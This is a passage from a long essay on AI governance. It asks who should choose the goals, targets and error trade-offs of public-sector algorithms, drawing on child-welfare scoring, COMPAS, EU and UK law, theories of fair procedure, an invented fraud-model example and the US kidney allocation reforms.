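According to that report, reviewers look for gaps in required documentation or practice. An ACS spokesperson told The Markup that reviewers may also direct investigators to interview relatives, refer a family to services or consult the agency's lawyers. ACS has not studied whether these reviews affect what happens to children, and considers an experiment infeasible. It could still get some idea of a review's effect by comparing the later outcomes of families just above and just below the cut-off, since these families probably have much in common.

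Front-line workers can weaken an objective by ignoring the score. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers disregarded middling scores, paid attention to very high or low ones, and were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. New York's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) doesn't show staff the score, so they can't respond to it this way, though reviewers can infer that the cases they receive ranked highly.

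ACS doesn't tell families or their lawyers about the score either, which makes it hard for them to challenge the model in court. When state auditors asked whether the public could complain about the algorithm, the agency replied that "there would be no basis for a complaint" because staff make the final decision, according to Vice. That may reassure a parent who fears that a computer will take their child away, but not one who thinks the agency is looking for the wrong thing. ACS does have an advisory group on its models, which includes legal advocates and people who have been through the child-welfare system.

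The city's Local Law 35 requires agencies to report each year on every algorithmic tool they use, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. They reported 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) objects that ACS now has six algorithms with very little public oversight, and that the annual reports say too little about their data and use. The latest report does give the severe-harm model's target and the years of its training data, but it doesn't list the model's inputs. The Markup counted 279 inputs in an earlier version, including the mother's age and the family's neighbourhood.

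This law governs disclosure and lets the agency choose the goal. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reports that a state audit in August 2026 found the city still had no finished requirements for approving AI tools.

### Buying software, making policy

Many agencies buy their software instead of developing it. In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue that agencies can make policy this way without the procedure that policy normally requires. When a US federal agency makes a binding rule, it usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and give reasons that a court can review. Federal law exempts contracts and internal management from the comment procedure. Purchasing has its own rules, but they serve other ends, such as a good price and fair competition between bidders, and in general only a losing bidder can challenge the result. Yet choosing a target variable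 or a threshold may settle the same kind of question as writing a rule.

In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis challenged a judge's use of COMPAS in sentencing, partly because of how the software treated gender. The state said the software compared each offender with a group of the same gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that officials had ever deliberated about this choice, and concluded that they had left it to the vendor. The state had also received advice to test COMPAS on its own population, but had not done so before the judge used it in sentencing Loomis.

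Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to keep using the scores if reports to them disclosed that the tool had not been tested on the state's own population, that its method was secret and that there were concerns about racial disparities. It is unclear what a judge without statistical training should do with such warnings. Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. The federal government's lawyer conceded that the use of gender raised "a serious constitutional question", but argued that this case was unsuitable for settling it because nobody, including the state that had bought the software, knew how COMPAS used gender. The Court declined to hear the case.

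A vendor's default setting can also become policy. Amazon's facial-recognition service had a default similarity threshold of 80%. The American Civil Liberties Union tested the service at that setting and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrestees. Amazon recommended 99% for many police uses, but a police force that kept the default accepted far more false matches in return for fewer missed ones.

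Even the decision to use one model for everyone can be a policy choice. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture relied on a fraud-detection system to bar several grocers serving East African Muslims from the food-stamp programme. The system had flagged large purchases made minutes apart and payments in whole dollars. A reporter found innocent explanations for both patterns. Customers shared transport, bought meat by the dollar and sometimes bought a whole goat to freeze. A model that allowed for different shopping habits might not have flagged these purchases.

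Some agencies can't say what they bought a system to achieve. Mulligan and Bamberger cite research by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who requested records on six algorithmic programmes from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to address or how to measure its success.

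### Designing a model as writing a rule

The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg compares model design with rulemaking in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*. In large decision systems, some people set goals, others turn those goals into criteria, and others apply the criteria to each case. A data scientist who chooses a target variable is writing criteria, even if the agency regards the job as technical support.

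A homelessness tool in Santa Clara County, California, predicts who will cost public services the most in the next year, so that the county can give those people priority for permanent housing. Levy and colleagues think this may be justifiable, because high costs may indicate high need and the savings could help others. But young people who cost little now may suffer more in the long run. If officials haven't already decided how to weigh these concerns, the model's creators make housing policy when they choose what it predicts.

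Strandburg argues that an agency using a complex model can still explain the outcome the model predicts, the inputs, the training data, the tests and how staff should combine the score with other evidence. Agencies sometimes say such models are impossible to explain, but they can give reasons for an objective even if nobody can follow the calculation. However, they can't read the rule and notice its mistakes. Researchers caught the error about asthma patients in the hospital data, mentioned earlier, only because they had also trained a simpler model that people could read.

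American courts have dealt with similar choices outside machine learning. Mulligan and Bamberger discuss a 1974 ruling that the federal parole board should have invited public comment on a scoring formula, because the formula would substantially affect later decisions. In 1996 another court rejected an internal memo that turned a requirement for "appropriate" fences around dangerous animals into a minimum height of eight feet. In 1990 a court sent a mine-safety decision back to the agency, which had considered false negatives from carbon monoxide monitors but not false positives. An agency that sets a risk threshold without considering both kinds of error is open to the same criticism.

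Rulemaking would give an objective clearer authority, but people could still disagree with the objective. Few people take part in rulemaking. Strandburg cites a study of eight rules from two federal agencies on which no individual citizen had commented. The federal procedure also doesn't bind the cities, counties and state courts that run many of the systems in dispute, though states have their own procedures.

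### The case for leaving it to the agency

Legislators don't have time to choose every target and threshold, and often lack the expertise. Strandburg accepts that they have to delegate. If ACS needed a full public procedure each time it retrained its model, it might keep using an old model long after the model's accuracy had declined. Judges aren't specialists either. Stephen Breyer argued in 1986, before joining the Supreme Court, that close judicial review could make agencies abandon or change projects regardless of the projects' merits.

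Agencies may also lack the skill to do better. Mulligan and Bamberger acknowledge that agencies often buy a finished product because they have a realistic view of what their staff can do. They propose shared teams of experts, modeled on the federal government's 18F technology unit. The government closed 18F in March 2025, which makes that solution harder to rely on.

These are good arguments for leaving the choice of algorithm and routine retraining to specialists, but weaker ones for leaving them the target, the threshold and the permitted uses. People can have a view on whether serious neglect should count as severe harm without understanding decision trees. Greater skill inside government also doesn't guarantee openness, since ACS had its own data team and still withheld its scores from the families it ranked.

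Mulligan and Bamberger would exempt tools for purely internal management. ACS could say that its model qualifies because it only chooses which investigations to check. But if a check leads to more interviews with a family, the model affects people outside the agency, and the exemption is harder to defend.

### What national and European law settles

The European Union's AI Act rules out one goal directly. Article 5 prohibits using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling them or on their personality traits and characteristics. The ban also covers selling such a system or putting it into service for that purpose. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on penalties have applied since 2 August 2025.

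The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The European Commission's guidelines also place forecasts about locations generally outside the ban, so a program like PredPol would normally remain lawful. The Act therefore forbids some methods but does not set the goal police should pursue.

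For other systems, the Act mainly governs risk and documentation. It classes many tools for policing and public benefits as high-risk, and requires their providers to record what each system is "designed to optimise for". Regulators can ask for that record, but the public has no vote on its contents. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for such uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

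On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped the System Risk Indication (SyRI), a Dutch government system that combined records from different public bodies to flag people for possible benefit, tax or labour fraud. The court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. One reason was that the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people concerned could check how the system worked. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and its judgment limited only how the government could pursue it.

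Britain relies mostly on disclosure and safeguards, neither of which determines what a system should achieve. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments, and some of the public bodies they sponsor, to publish details of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more decisions without human involvement, but people must be able to contest significant ones and ask for a human to intervene.

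British courts can require a public authority to make its own choices. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The court required clearer limits but did not say whom the police should look for. It also found that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. The supplier had kept details of the training data confidential, but the court held that this didn't relieve the police of their own duty to check.

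In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems, assess their impact, monitor them and give people a way to appeal. The assessment must state the system's purpose and expected benefit, but the agency chooses that purpose. A July 2025 executive order does constrain the product's goal, by requiring agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Neither document applies to a police department or county court that buys its own software.

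### Council votes and police software

Some American cities require elected councillors to vote before officials acquire surveillance technology. Oakland's 2018 ordinance requires the city council to approve both the purchase and a policy stating the authorised uses. Before approving a tool, councillors must determine that its benefits outweigh its costs. Officials need fresh approval to use it for a new purpose. The ordinance gives councillors control over a tool's purpose, but they can approve software without discussing its target variable or how it weighs errors.

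Cities can go further and reject the goal. Santa Cruz, PredPol's home city, banned predictive policing in 2020, and Oakland did so the following year. Cities can also give police more freedom, as San Francisco's voters did in 2024 when they let police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval. New York City's POST Act requires police to publish policies for their surveillance tools but does not require a council vote.

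Police purchases in the San Francisco Bay Area show why it matters which uses are authorised. *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software* (Firstenberg, 2026) reports that many local agencies are buying software from Peregrine Technologies that lets police combine and analyse data from separate systems. The company's founders spent 18 months driving around the East Bay trying to sell it to police departments. In 2026 the company raised $250 million at a valuation of $6.8 billion. Critics fear that the software threatens privacy and could increase racial profiling.

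A court that buys COMPAS gets a particular prediction, but a police force that buys a general data-analysis tool may not decide what to use it for until later. Detectives could first search for a suspect's car, and a commander could later use the same records to rank people for surveillance. A council that approved only the purchase would have authorised the tool without settling its objective. Under a rule like Oakland's, the commander would need a new vote if the approved policy didn't cover that use.

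Funders can also influence the choice. Levy and colleagues note that federal counterterrorism money after the September 11 attacks encouraged local police departments to develop surveillance programmes. A council may then be voting on a project that began with the funder's priorities.

Vendors sometimes try to restrict what a government does with their products. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models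 was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. The dispute concerns permitted uses rather than a training target.

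## What a fair procedure for settling the goal would require

A legislature, an agency or a software company can settle an objective without giving the people it disadvantages any reason to accept it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, starts from what the philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the fact that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about value. Even someone who had found the true moral theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else of it by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful system would mean imposing it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles instead of trying to identify the correct ones. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that a system's principles need wide endorsement from the people whose lives it affects.

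Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles, and each gives limited help to an agency choosing an objective:

- People may already share some principles for different reasons, as they do with human rights. But the most widely accepted rights forbid certain harms and don't determine which goals come first. Agreement on words can also be shallow. A review of 84 documents on AI ethics found that they converged on principles such as fairness and transparency but differed over what these meant.
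- Rawls's "veil of ignorance" is a thought experiment about what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. They might agree to protect the worst off without agreeing on how much everyone else should give up.
- People can vote or combine their preferences, but the result can depend on the method, as it did when three groups averaged their thresholds for the child-welfare hotline.

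### Three options for a benefit-fraud model

More detailed proposals are easier to compare using an invented case. An agency pays benefits to 10,000 people, of whom 200 are committing fraud. Of the 9,800 honest claimants, 2,000 have earnings that change from month to month. The agency wants a model to choose whom to investigate, and it stops a person's payments for six weeks during the investigation.

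Option A predicts any overpayment, including honest mistakes. Options B and C predict fraud. B treats a missed fraud as nine times as bad as investigating an honest person, while C treats the two errors as equally bad.

| Option | Frauds found | Honest people investigated, steady earnings | Honest people investigated, irregular earnings | Money recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 240 | 300 | £580,000 |
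| B | 100 | 180 | 120 | £350,000 |
| C | 40 | 14 | 6 | £120,000 |

No option beats another on every measure. A recovers the most money, B finds the most fraud and C stops payments to the fewest honest people. People with irregular earnings do worst under A because their changing pay leads to more mistakes in their benefits. An honest person with irregular earnings has a 15% chance of being investigated under A, 6% under B and 0.3% under C.

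### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed "accountability for reasonableness" in 1997, for insurers and health authorities that have to refuse some treatments. Daniels (2000) explains in *Accountability for reasonableness* that some countries had set up national commissions to write principles for these decisions, but the principles reportedly proved too general and unclear in practice. He thinks people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles.

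Wong's *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* applies the idea to algorithms. An algorithm generally can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness, just as a health system can't pay for everything patients reasonably want, so in both cases someone has to turn down a reasonable claim. The table applies Wong's version of the four conditions to the fraud model.

| Condition | What the agency would have to do |
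|---|---|
| Publicity | Publish its choice of target and cost ratio, its reasons, and who gains and loses, in plain language |
| Relevance | Rely on reasons that people seeking fair terms of cooperation would accept as relevant, and test them with a broad range of those affected |
| Appeal and revision | Let people challenge the choice, and reconsider it when new evidence or arguments appear |
| Enforcement | Answer to a public regulator that checks the other three |

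Wong adds the plain-language account of gains and losses. Wong also requires public regulation, whereas the health-care version in *The four conditions of 'accountability for reasonableness'* allows voluntary regulation.

A poll would not satisfy these conditions. Wong discusses researchers who asked people to vote on which facts an algorithm could fairly use, then designed the algorithm to follow the results. The voters never had to give each other reasons. In a similar vote on the fraud model, a shift worker on the losing side wouldn't learn why the others disagreed or get to tell them what six weeks without money is like.

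The relevance condition is the hardest to apply because Daniels and Sabin don't define the "fair-minded" people whose judgement it relies on. Wong draws on a stricter test from the philosopher Gabriele Badano, which requires decision-makers to look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. Since any choice creates losers, they should pick the option most acceptable to the people who like it least. They must compare the claims of individuals, and can't override a vulnerable person's claim by appealing to overall efficiency.

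This test favours C. Choosing C over A gives up £460,000, but that is only 46 pence for each of a million taxpayers, and losing 46 pence is far less serious than going six weeks without income. But the same reasoning favours no investigations at all, unless undetected fraud seriously harms some individual, for example by draining a fixed fund so that other claimants go unpaid. Daniels says reasonable people disagree about how to add up benefits to different people, and Badano's test answers much of that question in advance. Under the original relevance condition, participants could still defend any of the three options.

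Friedman (2008), in *Beyond Accountability for Reasonableness*, argues that the four conditions don't achieve their purpose of giving even the losers reason to abide by a decision. Under option B, a shift worker could hear the agency's reasons, appeal, lose and still think nine is the wrong number. The procedure can at most give this worker a reason to treat B as legitimate until they can get it changed, without showing that B is right. That reason is weak if the appeal could never have succeeded.

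### Public reason

*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) describes a dispute in which a bank refuses someone a loan and explains how its model works, but the applicant rejects the standards behind the explanation. If the bank's standards always prevail, its explanations become a formality, but if the applicant's always do, anyone can block even a careful and accurate system. Binns proposes settling such disputes through public reason, the idea that people who exercise power must justify it on grounds that all reasonable people could accept. Equality of opportunity might be one such ground, but the doctrine of a particular church is not.

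This test would rule out some reasons for the fraud model. If investigators used to single out members of one religion, the agency couldn't defend a model that had learned to do the same from their records. Binns applies the test to complaints too, so claimants whom investigators used to favour because of their religion couldn't object merely because they had lost that advantage. The agency would also have to defend its factual assumptions. For example, if people who move house often are more likely to commit fraud, some would say it is wrong to investigate them unless moving causes fraud and isn't just correlated with it.

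But public reason doesn't determine a cost ratio. Supporters of B can say that fraud takes money meant for people in need, and supporters of C that honest people shouldn't go without income. People can accept both reasons and still disagree about how much each should count. Even A could be publicly justified as a way to recover overpayments, though the agency would struggle to defend it as a fraud model when 540 of the 600 people it investigates are honest. Binns calls public reason only a partial answer, and expects its exact principles to emerge from reflection among equal citizens.

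### Public scrutiny of the whole system

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that Binns's approach leaves citizens too passive because it judges justifications by a rational standard beyond political dispute. Pamuk also criticises two popular ways of explaining automated decisions.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a person to get another result. An agency might tell a claimant that it would not have investigated them if they had kept less money in the bank. This can be useful, but the agency chooses which change to mention, and the claimant can't check the reasoning. People who depend on the payments have little choice but to make that change. When they do, they fit the model's patterns better, which makes the system harder to reform.

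Another option is to publish technical details of the model. Few claimants or officials can interpret these, so they rely on experts, who often work for the company that built the system.

Pamuk proposes a "system-level justification" instead. Officials would publicly defend the measure the system optimises, how well its developers trained it to do that, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. For option B, a minister would have to explain why a missed fraud counts nine times as much as a needless investigation, and why an honest person with irregular earnings is more likely to be investigated than one with steady earnings.

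One of Pamuk's examples is the American "Catch and Revoke" policy of March 2025, under which the State Department used AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. If the department told a student which phrases had led it to revoke their visa, other students would learn what not to say. Officials defending the policy in public would have to explain how they defined support for terrorism and how they weighed wrongly revoking a visa against missing a sympathiser.

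Allegheny County was open about its child-welfare tool but did not offer this kind of defence. It published much of its data and its methods, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased. Pamuk objects that county officials never justified their goals in a public forum that could reach the families most affected.

The minister's reasons can be partisan. Legislators, campaigners, the press and voters decide whether to accept them, and can punish the minister politically if they don't. Pamuk points out that England's 2020 grades formula broke no law, yet public anger over it led Ofqual's head and the education department's most senior civil servant to resign. But benefit claimants under suspicion have far less political influence than a whole year group of pupils and their parents. Pamuk accepts that this kind of accountability depends on an engaged public and effective sanctions,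 and that it comes after the decision. A resignation doesn't help a claimant who has already missed six weeks' rent. That is a reason to involve claimants at the design stage too, as Pamuk would in a fully democratic system.

### Where the proposals conflict

The table shows what each proposal would require of the agency.

| Question | Accountability for reasonableness | Public reason | System-level justification |
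|---|---|---|---|
| Can the minister rely on the party's values? | Only if fair-minded people would accept them as relevant | Only by restating them in terms that all reasonable people could accept | Yes, openly |
| Which option should the agency choose? | C under the stricter test, otherwise any it can support with relevant reasons | Any it can defend on shared grounds | Any the government can defend politically |
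| What can the losers do? | Appeal, and seek a revision | Reject the justification and seek a sanction or a new decision | Campaign, protest and vote |

Suppose the minister defends B by saying that strict enforcement teaches respect for work, a belief the governing party holds strongly. Pamuk would allow this defense and let the public respond, while Binns would require a justification that didn't depend on that belief. Under Binns's requirement, the minister would have to leave out the real reason, so nobody could challenge it. But if any openly stated reason is enough, as Pamuk would allow, a government can defend a harsh policy by appealing to its supporters' dislike of claimants. An agency could get some of the benefits of both approaches by requiring the minister to disclose the real reason and also give one that claimants could accept. The second requirement matters most where the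 people who lose from the policy have too few votes to punish the government.

### Whether more participation is the answer

*Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. It argues that wider participation meets no real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, leads to injustice through the resources it takes, and creates moral blind spots. Himmelreich also considers wider participation the wrong response to the injustices behind the calls for it, and would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

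Existing institutions often leave the objective to whoever builds or buys the system, as New York's legislature did with the child-protection agency's model. Binns adds that legislators can't foresee how every system will develop, and that an agency that must account for its goals and limits has to work them out more fully. These points weaken the charge of duplication, but they also support Himmelreich's remedy. Requiring an agency to publish and defend its target would solve part of the problem without public meetings.

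*Power to the People?* (2022), a study of participatory AI, partly agrees with Himmelreich. It warns against relying on participation for decisions that democratic institutions and law should make, and says coercive law enforcement needs stronger forms of legitimacy. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) disagree with Himmelreich. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, they argue that eight common objections to democratising AI are misconceptions, though they accept that it may have drawbacks. For the fraud model, it is probably best to give claimants a strong role in shaping the choice and leave the final decision to someone voters can remove.

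### Cost, delay and expertise

*The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, responds to the complaint that public consultation costs too much by noting that cities already pay for it on physical infrastructure. It proposes consulting more on riskier systems and counting the cost of harmful systems as well as the cost of consultation.

The existing policy stays in force while people deliberate, so delay isn't neutral. Each extra month harms irregular earners if the agency already uses option A, and lets fraud continue if it makes no checks. The agency could set a deadline for the decision and, until then, keep paying people while it investigates them.

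*The urban right to AI* proposes giving residents power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and leaving technical work within those limits to specialists. The boundary is not always clear, because a default loss function can change who gets help. Specialists should bring a technical choice back to the participants if it substantially changes whom the agency investigates.

### Unequal power and capture

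Including people in a decision doesn't guarantee them influence over it. Daniels cites a study of committees that decided on new health-care technologies, in which the only lay member of the heart committee was less effective than the three lay members of the cancer committee. Wong worries that a demand for rational argument could exclude people who express themselves in other ways, and suggests also allowing personal stories.

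Organised interests can also capture the process. A company that sells fraud software can send someone to every meeting, while a shift worker may have to give up a day's pay to attend one. The agency could pay participants and fund an independent technical adviser for claimants. Claimants would still have to trust an expert, but one who didn't work for the agency or its supplier.

### Majorities, minorities and rights

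*Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a system can reflect majority values and still place serious burdens on minorities. Irregular earners are about a fifth of honest claimants but account for more than half of the needless investigations under option A. If the agency used the recovered money to raise everyone's benefits, the other honest claimants might prefer A and could outvote irregular earners by nearly four to one.

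Giving each group a veto would let irregular earners block A, but if A were already in force, the other groups could use their vetoes to keep it. A more limited safeguard would be to cap the share of honest people in any group who could face investigation. A 7% cap, for example, would rule out A but still let the agency choose B or C. Someone would have to set the cap, and the people most at risk should have a strong say in it.

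Some goals should be ruled out regardless of how people vote. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, hold that general requirements of justice, such as non-discrimination, limit the decisions a fair process can reach. Gabriel likewise thinks that harmful or oppressive uses of AI may need limits even where a society widely supports them. The agency therefore couldn't investigate people because of their religion, even if a large majority approved. Courts can enforce such limits, as the Dutch court did when it stopped SyRI, but they will seldom find that rights require a cost ratio of one instead of nine.

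### A checklist

Bambauer and Zarsky, in *Fair-Enough AI*, complain that frameworks for governing AI avoid setting priorities among values. The questions below don't rank values either, but an agency should answer them before anyone sets the priorities.

1. Who takes part? The agency should include people who would bear each kind of error, with several members from any group likely to bear most of them. For the fraud model, that means irregular earners as well as taxpayers, other claimants and investigators.

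2. Is not building the system an option? *Democratising AI* (2023) counts whether to use AI at all as one of the decisions that the public should influence. Participants should be able to compare the model with random checks or no model, and to change what happens after a flag. If payments continued during an investigation, a false positive would do much less harm, and some supporters of C might accept B.

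3. What evidence on the trade-offs do participants see? They need to know what the label counts, and how each option and the current practice would affect each group. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, warns that an algorithm's statistical properties are a poor guide to what happens to people. Participants should therefore see how many people fell behind on rent, as well as the error rates. They should also see results for several cost ratios, so that the agency can't present its preferred figure as the only reasonable one.

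4. Who is bound by the result? The agency should state at the start whether the participants' conclusion is binding or advisory. If it is advisory, the agency should publish its reasons for any departure from it. The contract should stop the supplier from changing the target or threshold without permission. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023), in *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, argue that the public also needs standing in court and a chance to see and contest an organisation's documentation.

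5. When does the agency reopen the decision? It should fix a review date and also list events that trigger an earlier review, such as a new target, a harsher penalty or a rise in needless investigations of one group. Gabriel warns that a whole society can be wrong about what is acceptable, as many past societies were about serious injustices. People outside the original group should therefore be able to request a review too, including those who only discover that the model affects them when their payments stop.

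## Procedures that have been tried

Since the 1980s, a national computer system has determined which American patients get the first offer of a kidney from a dead donor. Between 2003 and 2014, the people who run it rewrote its rules in public, with hearings and published simulations, and discarded three drafts. The researcher David Robinson describes this process in *Voices in the Code* (2022) and in a recorded discussion with Rosenblat for the institute Data & Society.

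### Kidneys without an agreed goal

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs the US organ transplant system under a 1984 law. Its bylaws reserve at least a quarter of its board seats for transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families. People whose kidneys fail can survive on dialysis, in which a machine cleans their blood, but nearly all of them would live longer with a transplant. In July 2012, 92,696 people were waiting for a kidney.

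By the early 2000s the kidney allocation system prioritised patients mainly by their time on the waiting list. In its consultation paper *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), OPTN acknowledged that kidney allocation had "no agreed upon central goal", whereas the rules for livers and lungs aimed to reduce deaths. For two decades people had accepted the kidney rules without settling their purpose, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein describes. But the system often gave kidneys that could last for decades to people with few years to live. Younger patients who received older kidneys outlived them and needed another transplant. The dispute was over how far to favour the patients who would gain the most years of life.

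Hundreds of people took part over nine years, including surgeons, patients, donors' relatives and members of the public. They could speak at hearings and forums and comment on drafts, but OPTN's board made the decision and had to follow federal law. A separate body, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, simulated who would get kidneys under each proposal, so everyone could argue from the same figures without hiring a statistician.

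### Counting the years gained

The committee in charge first proposed ranking patients for most kidneys by "life years from transplant", or LYFT:

LYFT = expected survival with the transplant − expected survival on dialysis

In OPTN's example, a 55-year-old with diabetes has a median survival of 7.6 years with a transplant and 4.0 years without one, a gain of 3.6 years. The committee also decided to count each year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year, because patients report a worse quality of life on it. If the new kidney worked for all 7.6 years, this weighting would raise the patient's score to 4.4.

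Some of these choices looked technical but affected which patients came first. The committee considered counting survival only up to a fixed limit, between 10 and 30 years, but chose median survival instead. A short limit would have favoured patients who were likely to die soon on dialysis, while a long one would have favoured those who could live for decades with a transplant.

OPTN presented the plan in Dallas in February 2007. After doctors and researchers had spoken that morning, Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys, objected. He had put off needing a transplant by staying healthy, and a rule that maximised life-years would penalise him for this by sending kidneys to younger people. His daughters had inherited the disease and would face the same penalty.

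The simulations supported Grawe's point. Under the plan, the share of transplants going to people in their twenties would triple, and the share going to people over 50 would fall by about half. The committee dropped the plan, although it produced more life-years than any other plan they had tested. Robinson credits both Grawe's appeal and the clarity of the figures, and it is hard to say which mattered more. Patients also told the committee they wanted their priority to rise as they waited. They feared that otherwise people with low scores would lose hope and might even stop dialysis.

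### A weight that changed with the kidney

The 2008 paper proposed a compromise formula:

Score = 0.8 × LYFT × (1 − DPI) + DT × (0.8 × DPI + 0.2) + 0.04 × CPRA

DT is the number of years a patient has spent on dialysis. DPI, the donor profile index, runs from 0 for the kidneys likely to last longest to 1 for those likely to fail soonest. CPRA is the percentage of donors whose organs the patient's immune system would probably attack, so the last term helps people who are hard to match.

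Suppose patient A would gain 10 years from a transplant and has been on dialysis for 2, while patient B would gain 4 years and has been on dialysis for 8. Leave out CPRA and, for simplicity, assume each patient would gain the same from any kidney.

| Kidney | DPI | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Worst | 1 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

For the best kidneys, the formula counted one extra year of life as much as four years on dialysis, and for the worst it gave extra years of life no weight. People who disagreed about fairness and benefit could each find kidneys that were allocated the way they preferred, and anyone could see how much weight the formula gave to each.

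OPTN expected a gain of 3,402 life-years in the first year, but some groups would do better than others. The table shows the projected share of transplants going to some of these groups.

| Group | Existing system | 2008 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 12.9% | 21.6% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 37.8% | 29.5% |
| Aged 65 and over | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| African American | 32.5% | 37.7% |
| White, non-Hispanic | 47.4% | 41.1% |

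The formula was therefore not better than the old system in every respect for anyone who cared about older patients' chances. One of the committee's main reasons for choosing it was that it did more for ethnic minorities than any other option the committee had tested.

### Age matching and the law

The LYFT formula failed for a more practical reason. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) says that people found it too complex, because a patient's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next. Hospitals need to keep medical tests up to date for patients near the top of the list, and they couldn't do that if those patients kept changing.

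People at a 2009 forum, which included several patients' organisations, suggested matching by age as a simpler rule. A 2011 draft proposed giving the best fifth of kidneys to the patients likely to live longest with one, and offering the rest first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Older patients would keep roughly the same chance of a transplant but would usually get an older kidney.

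Federal officials warned that this could breach the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, and OPTN abandoned it. Eidelson (2013), in *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act*, explains that the law lets a federally funded programme use age as a proxy for a characteristic that it needs to know in order to operate normally but cannot practically measure. An official told the committee that it could still use age to estimate survival, because age was a suitable proxy for conditions such as heart disease that OPTN's data did not record.

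The law ruled out the open use of age but allowed a less visible use, as one factor in an estimate of how long a patient will survive after a transplant. Under the kidney allocation rules that took effect on 4 December 2014, the 20% of adults with the longest estimated survival get priority for the best 20% of kidneys. The estimate also uses diabetes, previous transplants and time on dialysis. Patients who are very hard to match, previous living donors and local children still come ahead of this group.

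For most other kidneys, waiting time is again the main factor in a patient's priority, but it is now counted from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joined the list later. Patients also get points for other factors, such as having donated an organ, which earns four points, the same as four years of waiting.

OPTN projected 8,380 extra life-years annually. That figure and the one for the 2008 formula come from different simulations, so comparing them doesn't show that the compromise was better.

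### What the kidney debate left out

The change to the waiting-time clock may have mattered as much as the argument about life-years. People with poor access to health care tend to join the list late, and the old rule penalised them for it. After 2014 the racial gap in the chance of a transplant narrowed greatly, and Robinson attributes much of this to the new clock.

Eidelson criticizes the legal test, which is whether age predicts survival well enough, because many older patients object to something else. They may accept the prediction and still feel that the rule publicly treats their lives as worth less, which a better survival model can't address. The statute requires OPTN to distribute organs "equitably" but doesn't specify whether favouring people with longer to live is fair.

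Geography also received little attention in the debate. Median waiting times differed by more than a factor of two between parts of the country, and where patients lived affected their chances of a transplant more than any other factor that wasn't supposed to matter. Robinson read thousands of pages of records from the decade of consultation on kidneys and found hardly any discussion of it. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New York patient who urgently needed a lung, sued over a rule that could send a nearby donor's lungs to a less urgent patient in New Jersey, because New Jersey was a separate zone. Less than a week later, OPTN replaced the zones for lungs with circles around the donor's hospital.

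Robinson says the participants reached no consensus on the result, only "a kind of earned, mutual acquiescence", and were partly worn down by the time they settled. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reports that Robinson had by then interviewed ten experts, including the surgeon who chaired the committee. Such interviews are good evidence about the people who took part for ten years, but they can't show what a 60-year-old who now has less chance of a good kidney thinks of the rule.

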